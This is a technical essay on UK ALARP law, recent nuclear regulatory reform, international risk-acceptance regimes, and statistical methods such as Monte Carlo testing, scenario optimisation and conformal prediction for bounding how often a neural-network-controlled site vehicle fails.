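Starting with good practice avoids a lot of analysis, but it can go wrong when inspectors overlook the word "relevant". The Taskforce's main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for Generic Design Assessment, the process in which British regulators examine a reactor design before construction. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Hitachi-GE argued that this was ALARP and pointed to experience abroad.

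Some ONR inspectors disagreed. They cited a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B as relevant good practice, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives included dual lifting systems, ramps and major changes to the building. One ramp needed a 230-metre structure, which would have meant redesigning the entire site. According to the Taskforce, the alternatives were grossly disproportionate and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a challenge that took significant time and money.

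The same reactor also acquired expensive air filters during its assessment, and the Taskforce estimates that they reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that limit is the public one of 1 mSv a year, then at the usual 5 per cent per sievert the filters reduced an exposed person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200 million. At £1.65 million per fatality, that reduction is worth less than a penny per person per year, or about £50,000 for 100,000 people over sixty years, before any disproportion factor.

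These case studies are the Taskforce's own accounts, and it chose not to reference the evidence behind them, so the inspectors' reasons are missing. As described, the fuel-pool case points more to misuse of the test than to a fault in it, since both HSE and ONR already tell inspectors to ask whether a practice fits the circumstances. The Taskforce also blames the companies. Many treat regulators' guidance as a list of requirements because they lack the expertise to argue for anything else, or expect an argument to cost more than an extra safety feature. Each added feature can then become the expected standard for the next plant. Companies can succeed when they do argue. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

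ONR first responded by announcing, in *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026), a new policy team to clear up misunderstandings of relevant good practice through workshops for inspectors and industry. Then, on 30 September 2026, it published a policy called "Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement", which emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and lets inspectors draw on practice from outside the nuclear industry.

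That last point could matter for learned controllers, because the nuclear industry has little experience of them and may need to borrow from carmakers or aviation. Borrowing also makes the fuel-pool mistake possible. An inspector who asked for a line-by-line review of a neural network's steering rules would be applying good practice for a different kind of software. The company would still have to address the concern behind the request, that a hidden flaw might steer the vehicle into people.

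### The dispute over gross disproportion

The word "gross" has become controversial. The Taskforce calls the case law inconsistent and quotes an earlier judgment in which the question was simply whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were disproportionate to the risk. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In his view, the employer had to show only that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

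*Baker* was a textile worker's civil claim for hearing damage caused by factory noise. It concerned the Factories Act 1961, which, like the 1974 Act, used the phrase "reasonably practicable". A majority of the Supreme Court found that, until the end of the 1980s, ordinary employers could rely on the noise limit in an official code of practice. The Taskforce reports disagreement over whether Lord Mance's comment binds other courts. HSE and ONR have kept the *Edwards* test, and ONR restated it in its October 2025 guide.

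In the example of the second positioning system, the dispute matters only if the price falls between £29,700 and whatever threshold gross disproportion would set. At £60,000, the company would have to buy the system if the disproportion factor were 3, but it could probably refuse if costs only had to be proportionate to benefits.

The Taskforce recommended settling the matter with regulations that replace gross disproportion with proportionality (Recommendation 8). Four of the considerations it listed are close to the existing test: the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of the possible harm, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. The other two are any relevant policy guidance and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity from going ahead. The last would be a real change, because ONR currently believes it has no authority to take account of national aims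 such as decarbonisation or a secure electricity supply. The Taskforce also noted that other countries do not use gross disproportion.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised regulations under section 15 of the Act, which lets ministers make health and safety regulations. (The Taskforce had named section 50, which covers the procedure for making them.) The government planned to consult industry and trade unions by summer 2026 and to finish before the end of the year. It also promised that no option would reduce the protection of workers or the public. That promise will be difficult to keep if the change has any effect, because some precautions that are compulsory at a factor of 3 or 10 would become optional. It is easier to keep if the regulations only restate the current test more clearly, but then they would not do what the Taskforce wanted.

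It is unclear how far the regulations have progressed. ONR's summer consultation dealt with the principles that inspectors use, not the statutory test. It closed on 18 September, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). In mid-September, World Nuclear News described new guidance on safety cases and a review of regulatory processes, but no consultation on gross disproportion. Its article covered the regulators' own work, so ministers may have opened a consultation that it didn't mention. Until new regulations are in force, a cautious dutyholder should assume that the *Edwards* test applies.

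The scope is also uncertain. The Taskforce wanted to define proportionality in the Act, which covers nearly every workplace, but the government spoke of helping employers in the nuclear industry. If the regulations apply only to nuclear sites, the same vehicle could face a stricter test in a warehouse than at one of those sites.

Practice may change before the law does. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), which regulators and the nuclear industry helped to write, stresses that the duty does not require minimising risk at any cost. If a risk is hard to distinguish from those of everyday life, the document advises using that fact to help decide when "enough evidence is enough". It also encourages a balance between probabilistic and conservative methods, which could make a nuclear inspector more willing to consider a statistical claim. It creates no new legal requirements, and its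 drafters did not assess whether it suits other industries. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, a commentary by barristers, says the push for proportionality could cause tension between ministers and the regulator.

### Criticisms of ALARP and of pricing lives

Long before the Taskforce, Robert Melchers (2001) questioned the ALARP approach in *On the ALARP approach to risk management*. His concerns included the vagueness of its central terms, its moral basis, and how openly regulators and companies reach their decisions. A company cannot be certain it has done enough until a court rules, and the people at risk may never learn which precautions it rejected.

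HSE accepts that there is no simple formula and presents the flexibility as an advantage, because companies can choose the method that suits them. It says it settles what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade unions, professionals and suppliers. This approach is adequate for forklift trucks, which have been discussed for decades, but much weaker for neural-network controllers, because there is little settled practice and companies have to rely on their own judgement.

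*ALARP and CBA all in the same game* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2015) criticises the use of cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a risk is ALARP. One worry is that the calculation makes a moral and political judgement look like a technical result. Defenders reply that the value of preventing a fatality describes what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life, and that every refusal of a precaution implies such a value anyway. If the company refuses a £300,000 positioning system that would avert 0.018 deaths, it has implicitly decided that preventing a death is not worth £16.7 million.

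I find nothing wrong with that reply as far as it goes, but it ignores who gains and who loses.

The loader bears the risk, while the company keeps whatever it saves on safety. A disproportion factor partly corrects for this by requiring the company to spend more to protect the loader than an ordinary cost-benefit test would.

Critics object to the gross disproportion factor because the value of preventing a fatality already reflects how much people want to be safe. Multiplying it by 3 or 10 seems to count that preference again, and the extra money might save more lives elsewhere. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* (Jones-Lee and Aven, 2011) examines how gross disproportion relates to cost-benefit analysis. Apart from fairness to the people at risk, the best defence of the factor is that the expected number of deaths is uncertain. That number is only as accurate as the probabilities used to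 calculate it, and a company has an incentive to choose low ones.

Suppose the company uses a factor of 3 and refuses the £100,000 positioning system because it exceeds the £89,100 threshold. If the vehicle is really ten times as dangerous as the company estimated, and the system would still remove nine-tenths of the risk, it would avert 0.18 deaths. That is worth £297,000 before applying any factor, nearly three times the system's price. With a factor of 10, the company would have bought the system despite its error. A large factor is therefore easier to justify for a learned controller, whose failure rate an engineer might well misjudge by that much, than for a machine with decades of accident records.

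## Other regimes that accept a quantified residual risk

Regulators outside British workplace law also let companies run a residual risk, and many quantify it. They differ mainly over when a company may stop making a system safer. Under ALARP, it may stop only when the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. Elsewhere it can often stop once the risk is below a fixed limit, or once the new system is no more dangerous than an old one. Under either rule, the company with the driverless vehicle would not need the argument's fifth premise, that no further measure is reasonably practicable.

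### Fixed limits

| Regime | Limit | What the applicant estimates |
|---|---|---|
| German railway principle (MEM) | 1 in 100,000 a year | A person's risk of death from the new system |
| Civil aviation | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | The frequency of each catastrophic failure condition |
| EU railway design targets | 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, depending on severity | The failure rate of each technical function |
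| US nuclear safety goals | 0.1 per cent of the risk from other causes | The risk of death to an average person near the plant |
| Dutch planning law | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | The risk of death at the site of a house, school or hospital |

MEM stands for "minimum endogenous mortality", the lowest natural death rate in the population. Engineers traditionally use the rate for children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries, which they put at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system must not noticeably raise this rate. By convention, a rise of up to 5 per cent counts as unnoticeable, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. The usual justification for the 5 per cent is that a person may be exposed to about twenty technical systems at once, but twenty systems at the limit would together double a child's risk of death. Children's death rates have fallen substantially since engineers chose the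 figure, so recalculating with current rates would at least halve the limit.

Aviation's figure comes from accident records. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1230*, past crashes with technical causes occurred about once in 10 million flying hours, and a large commercial aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one. Dividing that rate equally among them gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flying hour. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulates 90 million hours, so a condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in the fleet over that time.

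The manufacturer lists the failure conditions, works out which combinations of faults could produce each one, and adds up their probabilities. It must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Regulators do not accept failure probabilities for software, so a manufacturer could not meet the limit just by testing a neural network. The limit applies to each condition separately, so an aircraft with 500 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, would be five times as dangerous as the original calculation assumed.

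European railways use the same number within a broader procedure, the common safety method, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). A company that plans a significant change to a railway identifies the hazards and deals with each by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body then assesses the work.

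For explicit estimates, the European Commission (2015) added the two design targets. If the failure of a function could lead directly to an accident with many victims and multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the figure is once in 10 million hours. The Commission called these "design targets" to distinguish them from judgements about the total risk of the railway. Explicit estimates that use other criteria give the company more freedom. van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, describes the common practice of plotting probability against severity on a coloured grid, and notes that whoever draws the grid chooses the values along its edges.

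The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. A parallel goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to the same proportion of the risk from other causes. With the death rates that the NRC used, the limits are about 1 in 2 million a year for accidents and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer. Because the goals are proportions, the limits rise and fall with the other risks. Accidental deaths in the United States rose sharply after 2000, largely because of drug overdoses, so recalculating the accident limit with newer death rates would allow reactors to be more dangerous.

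The goals are policy rather than licence conditions. An operator compares its plant with them by carrying out a probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage the reactor and release radiation. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) recounts how the method gained acceptance after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Congress's auditors welcomed the method but warned the NRC against making it "the sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions", because data on risk were limited. The NRC later withdrew its approval of the study's executive summary, which had presented reactor accidents as less likely and less serious than fires or plane crashes. But the study itself had pointed to the type of failure that caused the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which suggests that such an assessment can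 help find weaknesses even when its overall risk estimate is doubtful.

Dutch planners may not allow a new house, school or hospital where a neighbouring chemical plant would push the yearly risk of death above one in a million. They calculate this risk for an imaginary person who stays unprotected at one spot for the whole year. The limit is the same as HSE's broadly acceptable boundary but, unlike that boundary, it is legally binding.

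### Comparison with an existing system

French railway engineers use GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). The applicant chooses an existing system that offers a comparable service, estimates its risk, and shows that the new system's total risk is no higher. Because the comparison is between total risks, a driverless metro may injure more people at its doors than the line it replaces if it prevents enough collisions to compensate.

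GAMAB has no fixed numerical limit; the limit comes from the accident record of the older system. Each improvement can therefore raise the standard for the next system. But whether a new system passes depends on how risk is measured. If a new line carries three times as many passengers at half the risk per journey, each passenger is safer but total deaths rise by half. The applicant and the regulator have to agree on the unit before they compare the systems.

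The EU's common safety method uses the same idea when a company compares its design with a reference system. That system must have proved acceptably safe in service and have similar functions and operating conditions. A company that replaces written steering rules with a neural network could probably show that the functions are similar, but it would find it harder to rely on the old system's safety record, because the two kinds of controller can fail in different situations.

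Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, nevertheless recommend this approach for machines with learned components. They suggest requiring such a machine to be globally at least equivalent to a conventional system or a human. They call this the most practical solution for now and say the technology is changing too quickly to settle on a fixed answer yet.

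The usual comparison for automated driving is with human drivers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed that regulators license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition known as a "positive risk balance". The commission did not say how much less. Whether a vehicle meets the condition also depends on which human drivers the applicant compares it with.

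Suppose careful drivers cover 95 per cent of all miles and cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, while drunk, exhausted or reckless drivers cover the other 5 per cent and cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles. The average is then 0.975. An automated car that causes 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles is 28 per cent safer than the average driver but 40 per cent more dangerous than a careful one. It will save many lives if it mostly replaces drunk drivers, but it will increase deaths if its buyers are mostly careful people.

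Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes both comparisons in the statement of safety principles that it requires ministers to write. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The car in the example could meet the second aim but not the first. The wording "careful and competent" resembles the test for careless driving, in which a court asks whether someone drove as a competent and careful driver would. A court can apply that test to a driver who has never had a crash, so a manufacturer may need to show how its vehicle behaves as well as how often it crashes.

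The Act does not quantify the standard. Ministers have to consult on the principles and lay them before Parliament. In June 2025 the Department for Transport called for evidence on, among other things, how to define and measure the standard. It planned at that time to bring the whole regime into force in the second half of 2027. Until the principles are settled, a manufacturer cannot know whether a statistical bound on crashes would be enough.

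### ALARA and the duty to keep reducing

In radiation protection, the counterpart of ALARP is ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". An operator must keep every dose below a legal limit and reduce it further as far as is reasonable, given economic and social factors. The International Commission on Radiological Protection first recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable" in 1959. The reasoning depends on the linear no-threshold model, under which even a dose below the limit is worth reducing if the reduction costs little.

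Holmes, an HSE official writing in a personal capacity, calls ALARP the British equivalent of ALARA in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. However, ALARA concerns radiation doses, while ALARP covers every risk from work. The American version of ALARA also lacks a gross disproportion test. The American Institute of Physics reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. A rem is 10 mSv, so at the usual estimated risk of death of 5 per cent per sievert, this is about $10 million for each death averted. If a shield would save ten workers a tenth of a rem each, a plant should spend up to $5,200 on it. With a British disproportion factor of 3, the threshold would be $15,600.

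The United States is moving away from ALARA. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider fixed limits instead. In July, a report from Idaho National Laboratory proposed keeping the workers' limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) a year and removing every ALARA requirement below it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the report called the existing rules "overly effective" because 58 per cent of the people monitored at commercial light-water reactors in 2022 received no measurable dose. That figure shows that the rules work, but the laboratory would also need to show what the reductions cost to establish that the rules are wasteful.

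The Department of Energy, which regulates its own nuclear sites, was the first to move against ALARA, though early accounts of its position conflicted. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the energy secretary had initialled a memo against ALARA on 9 January. A week later, a spokesperson told ExchangeMonitor that the department had not removed or modified the standards "as of now" (*DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026). *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the department had stopped using ALARA by late July.

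The NRC (2026) published its own proposal on 1 July. It would keep the dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which operators take more protective measures as doses pass set thresholds. The NRC argues that the word "reasonably" has lost its force, and that inspectors and companies have come to expect any available dose reduction, however little it achieves. The UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce makes the same complaint about ALARP. The NRC adds that operators differ widely in what they will pay to avoid a dose, and generally pay much more than the official value of avoiding it.

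However, it did not find a scientific case for fixed limits alone. It kept the linear model because no alternative was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected a dose threshold below which cancer does not occur, citing a 2020 analysis which concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the workers' limit of 5 rem. This makes the proposal hard to defend on safety grounds. At 5 per cent per sievert, a year at the workers' limit carries a 1 in 400 risk of fatal cancer, two and a half times HSE's maximum for workers. The graded measures are meant to keep doses within the limit, so a company well below it would no longer have to adopt a cheap way of reducing doses further.

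Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says that the commission is "just removing the ambiguity", and the NRC expects industry practice to keep doses low. Companies with existing programmes could keep them, which may be why the NRC estimates that industry would save only $9.5 million a year. That estimate leaves out benefits the NRC could not quantify, and Nieh expects designers of new, smaller reactors to gain more than existing plants. Longstreth and colleagues, who support faster licensing, recommend assessing ALARA's value as part of a set of narrow adjustments, which seems wiser than removing ALARA before assessing it.

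Comments on the NRC's radiation rule closed on 31 August, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). The NRC had hoped to finish within months, but the rule appears to be still pending. The first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the president's order was a rule of 22 October that lets companies reuse test data from government demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

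### One controller under three rules

Suppose a human driver on the industrial site exposes each of twenty workers to a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. A learned controller would halve this to 1 in 20,000. Adding a £2,000 sensor that lasts ten years would halve it again to 1 in 40,000. Each of the three kinds of rule gives a different answer.

| Rule | Controller alone | Controller with sensor |
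|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 a year | Refuse | Refuse |
| At least as safe as the human driver | Approve | Approve |
| Duty to keep reducing the risk | Refuse | Approve |

The fixed limit here is the MEM figure. If it applied only to new systems, it would keep the human driver in place and leave the workers at twice the risk. A regulator who used HSE's upper limit for workers, 1 in 1,000, would approve both versions of the controller, so the result depends on which limit is used. The comparison avoids keeping the more dangerous driver but gives the company no reason to buy the sensor. Over ten years, the sensor would avert 20 × 10 × (1/20,000 − 1/40,000) = 0.005 deaths, worth £8,250 at HSE's 2008 value. It is therefore worth buying even without a disproportion factor, and a company with a duty to keep reducing the risk would have to fit it. The last verdict in the table assumes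 that no other reasonable precaution remains.

The company would also need different evidence for each rule. For a fixed limit, an upper bound on the controller's yearly risk is enough. For the comparison, the company must also know how dangerous the human driver is. If each of twenty workers faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, the site would see one death in 500 years on average, so the company could not estimate the risk from its own records. Figures from other sites would reflect different layouts, traffic and drivers. For the duty to keep reducing risk, the company needs to know how much the sensor would reduce it, and a bound on the controller's present risk gives only an upper limit on that reduction.

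Regulators can combine the rules to make up for their separate weaknesses. According to Holmes, HSE's framework allows a technology criterion, which requires the state of the art, alongside equity and utility. Being safer than an existing system is not one of these criteria and would not by itself satisfy a British inspector. The comparison still belongs in an ALARP case because the company could keep the human driver. If the controller were more dangerous than the driver, the company would have to explain why it was making the replacement.

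## What a probabilistic reachability result says

Under any of these rules, the company needs evidence of how often its learned controller fails. Engineers can turn random runs of the control loop into a bound in three main ways. They can count the failures, fit a set around the runs, or use the runs to calibrate a margin of error for a model. All three use nearly the same arithmetic.

### Counting failures

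In plain Monte Carlo testing, an engineer repeats random trials and counts the failures. The engineer first fixes the controller, the length of a run, the unsafe set, and the probability distribution of starting states and disturbances. For the site vehicle, a run might be one delivery with random load, tyre grip and sensor errors, and it fails if the vehicle enters a work zone. The engineer then draws *N* independent runs.

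Suppose that none of them fails. If the true failure probability *p* were greater than ε, the chance of *N* clean runs would be (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer therefore chooses *N* so that

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

A controller that fails more often than ε then has at most a β chance of passing. Taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

*N* ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/β) / ε.

| ε | Runs for β = 10⁻² | Runs for β = 10⁻⁶ | Runs for β = 10⁻¹² |
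|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 459 | 1,375 | 2,750 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 138,000 | 276,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 13.8 million | 27.6 million |

Lowering β requires relatively few extra runs, since squaring it only doubles the number, but lowering ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many.

If some runs fail, the engineer uses the binomial distribution to find the largest failure probability that would give at least a β chance of so few failures. One failure in 138,000 runs raises the bound only slightly, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but the company would now have a known way into a work zone to investigate. The engineer must also choose *N* before starting the runs, because adding runs until the count looks good produces false bounds more often than β allows.

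*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends the holdout method for checking an estimated reachable set. An engineer estimates the set from some runs of the system, then counts how many new runs leave it. The method works for any estimate, including one from a neural network, and requires no knowledge of the dynamics.

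### What ε and β mean

The violation probability ε limits how often deliveries end in a work zone. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the other parameter, β, reflects only the randomness of the sampling. β is not the probability of an accident, because the choice of test runs does not change how often the vehicle strays. A company that reports "99.9999 per cent confidence" with ε = 0.05 has shown, with near certainty, only that at most one delivery in twenty ends in a work zone.

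The probability that a controller which passed is unsafe also depends on which controllers the company tests, so β alone does not determine it. If every controller the company submits is worse than ε, every pass is false, however small β is. But a small β keeps the chance of a false pass low even over repeated attempts. If the company tests twenty versions, each on fresh runs, the chance that any version worse than ε passes is at most 20β, or 0.00002 when β is 10⁻⁶.

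### Fitting a set to the runs

Counting shows only how often the vehicle entered a particular zone. Scenario optimisation estimates the vehicle's whole reachable set and bounds the probability that the vehicle leaves the estimated set. The engineer chooses a family of shapes, such as upright rectangles on the site map, and computes the smallest one that contains every position the vehicle visited in the *N* runs.

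A rectangle has four adjustable numbers, one for each side, and usually no more than four of the runs determine where the sides go. The other runs could disappear without changing the result. This is why the rectangle will probably contain the next run as well. For a shape with *d* adjustable numbers, the guarantee holds if

Σ C(*N*, *i*) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *N*. With *d* = 1, this is the formula for failure-free testing. With *d* = 4, ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶, it requires about 213,500 runs instead of 138,000. If the finished rectangle misses every work zone, a random delivery enters one with probability at most ε.

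The formula applies to convex problems, in which a blend of any two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. An engineer may discard a few outlying runs to get a smaller set, but then needs more runs to keep the same ε and β.

Fitting and bounding with the same runs can take longer and give a looser bound than holding some runs back for testing. Dietrich and colleagues compared the holdout method with a version of scenario optimisation that bounds ε by finding which runs determined the set. Both methods had 3,000 simulated runs and used β = 10⁻⁹, and the holdout method used half the runs for fitting and half for testing. On a chaotic oscillator, the holdout method gave ε = 0.018 in about 15 seconds, while the scenario method gave 0.035 in 22 minutes. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, the holdout method gave 0.026 in less than a minute, while the scenario method gave 0.051 in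 five and a half hours.

Engineers also use scenario optimisation to check what a neural network has learned. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) uses random samples to determine how far to shrink a set of starting states that a network has marked as safe. The method needs (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1) samples, which is 75,683 for ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶. In a later check of a million states in the corrected set, the violation rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶. By the binomial calculation, that check alone would support ε of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with β = 10⁻⁶, so the first bound was very conservative.

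Other methods train a controller and a safety certificate together. A certificate is a function that proves a system safe if it meets certain conditions at every state. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a scenario version that needs 2(ln(1/β) + *d*)/ε samples, where *d* is the number of values the optimisation adjusts. With *d* = 1,000, ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶, that is about 20 million samples. According to the paper, some states may still violate the conditions. Here ε is a share of states, not of runs. One run passes through many states and may visit the violating ones more often than random sampling would suggest, so a certifier can't read ε as a failure rate per delivery.

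Dietrich and colleagues show that slightly enlarging a fitted set is an impractical way to make its probabilistic bound certain when the engineer knows only a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change. The number of samples must then grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Much of the difficulty is that, with many variables, a region that random sampling almost never hits can be wide, and the enlargement must be wide enough to allow for it. A ball that fills one millionth of a larger ball's volume has a hundredth of the larger ball's radius in three dimensions, but almost a third of it in twelve. The extra knowledge that the enlargement requires is also often enough to compute a sound bound directly.

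### Calibrating a margin of error

Conformal prediction is useful when engineers can model most but not all of a system. Suppose they know how a vehicle responds to steering but cannot model the errors of the neural network that estimates its position from camera images. They record 99 runs and note the largest position error in each. They then take the 95th smallest of these 99 errors as the margin.

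The largest error in a new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of falling within the margin. This holds however the errors are distributed, provided the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new run is no different in kind from the others.

The engineer then gives the margin to reachability software as if it were a hard limit on the error. If the computed set does not overlap any work zone, a random delivery stays out of them all with at least 95 per cent probability. The remaining 5 per cent is ε, which papers on conformal prediction usually call α or δ.

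Using the largest error in each run covers all the time steps at once. The cruder alternative sets a separate margin at each step and divides the permitted 5 per cent among the steps, which leaves only 0.05 per cent per step in a run of 100 steps. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, note that a finite margin requires at least (1 − ε)/ε calibration runs. That is 19 runs when ε is 5 per cent, 1,999 when it is 0.05 per cent, and 999,999 when it is one in a million.

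The 95 per cent in the ranking argument is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and the figure may be lower for the set actually drawn. With 100 runs and a target of 95 per cent, Huang and colleagues calculate that the margin falls short of the target in 43.6 per cent of calibration sets. They therefore choose a larger margin, using the second-largest error in the 100 runs instead of the fifth-largest. When they repeated the calibration 1,000 times, the larger margin fell short in 3.7 per cent of cases and the original one in 44.2 per cent.

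The cautious version therefore has a β as well as an ε. It needs at least 59 runs, by the same formula as failure-free testing, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. Its sets are 27 per cent larger by volume with 100 calibration runs, but only 3 per cent larger with 5,000. A certifier who reads "95 per cent coverage" in a safety case should ask which of the two guarantees that means.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

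Geng and colleagues combined conformal margins with reachability analysis for systems that rely on neural networks to interpret their sensors. Perception errors depend on where the machine is, so the method divides the state space into regions, calibrates a margin for each, and shares the total ε among the regions. A search procedure chooses the boundaries so that large errors in one region do not inflate the margin everywhere else.

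They tested the method on two simulated systems, with 4,000 runs for each and ε = 0.05. In the first, a neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill using position estimates from a second network, which reads camera images. Over 90 steps, the method's smallest reachable sets were 21 per cent smaller than those of the best rival, which varied the margin by time instead of by place. The computation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the rival. The second system was a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, a neural network to interpret the scans, and a simple hand-written controller. The software showed that the car stayed about 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps (five seconds), provided that the perception errors stayed within their margins; the 5 per cent allows for cases where they do not.

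Ma and colleagues studied machines with unknown dynamics, training one neural network to predict the next state and another to control the machine. They used 1,000 runs to calibrate the prediction error, then checked 2,000 new starting states with reachability analysis. On one of their seven simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, they obtained useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the rival controllers had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

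Their guarantee has a low ceiling, however. If all 2,000 starting states pass, their formula gives a probability of safety of at least

(1 − √(ln 40 / 4,000)) × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83.

The first factor accounts for checking only a sample of starting states, the second for prediction error, and the third for the chance of a misleading sample. Even with a perfect result, therefore, the upper bound on the failure probability is 17 per cent. The formula also assumes that the 90 per cent coverage of prediction errors holds for each starting state separately, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. Adding the separate chances of error would avoid that assumption but still give a bound above 10 per cent.

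Huang and colleagues learned a model of a linear system that had five state variables and was driven by random inputs instead of a neural controller. They calibrated the model's prediction error on 100 runs, with ε and β both 0.05. Their reachable sets contained nearly all of 10,000 test runs over five steps, or a quarter of a second.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) directly compared the three approaches in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. In the name of the guarantee, "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε. They tested sets for a chaotic oscillator with no controller, using β = 10⁻⁹. With 1,500 test runs, the average ε was 0.0226 for the holdout method and 0.0280 for conformal prediction. With 15,000 runs, the figures were 0.0073 and 0.0084.

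Conformal prediction performed worse because its error rate must be fixed before anyone sees the data. To use the observed number of violations, an engineer must allow for every number that might have occurred, which loosens the bound. The comparison found that an earlier paper had missed this correction. It recommends the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions, or scenario optimisation to obtain a set and its guarantee together. Conformal prediction can still improve a poor initial estimate of the set.

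| Work | System | Method | Horizon | ε | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Hill-climbing car, neural perception and control | State-dependent conformal margins with reachability | 90 steps | 0.05 | Average over calibration sets |
| Geng and colleagues | Model racing car, neural perception only | The same | 50 steps | 0.05 | Average over calibration sets |
| Ma and colleagues | Cart and pole, neural control | Conformal margins with reachability | 50 steps | 0.17 at best | Included in ε |
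| Huang and colleagues | Linear system, random inputs | Conformal margins with a learned model | 5 steps | 0.05 | 95 per cent |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Chaotic oscillator, no controller | Holdout test of a fitted set | One instant | 0.0073 | 1 − 10⁻⁹ |

The company wants to know how often the site vehicle's deliveries end in a work zone, and plain counting is the most direct way to find out. The conformal methods are worth their extra complexity if the company also needs to know how close the vehicle comes to people, or if it can collect data on the sensors but cannot simulate them.

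### Published bounds and safety limits

The ε the company needs depends on how often the vehicle runs and how often an entry into a work zone kills someone. As a rough illustration, suppose the vehicle makes 10,000 deliveries a year and one entry in 1,000 kills the most exposed loader. The loader's yearly risk is then about 10ε. Civil aviation's limit applies directly to ε if each run lasts one flight hour and a failure means a catastrophe.

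| Limit | ε needed | Failure-free runs for β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year | 10⁻⁴ | 138,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level, 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 10⁻⁷ | 138 million |
| Civil aviation, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | 13.8 billion |

An ε of 0.05 is 500 times the most lenient of these limits, and the oscillator's 0.0073 is 73 times that limit. The machines in the experiments were not necessarily dangerous, since 5 per cent is a convenient target for demonstrating a method and the true failure rate may be far lower. But a certifier can rely only on the bound, so none of these results would be enough for the site vehicle without much more testing.

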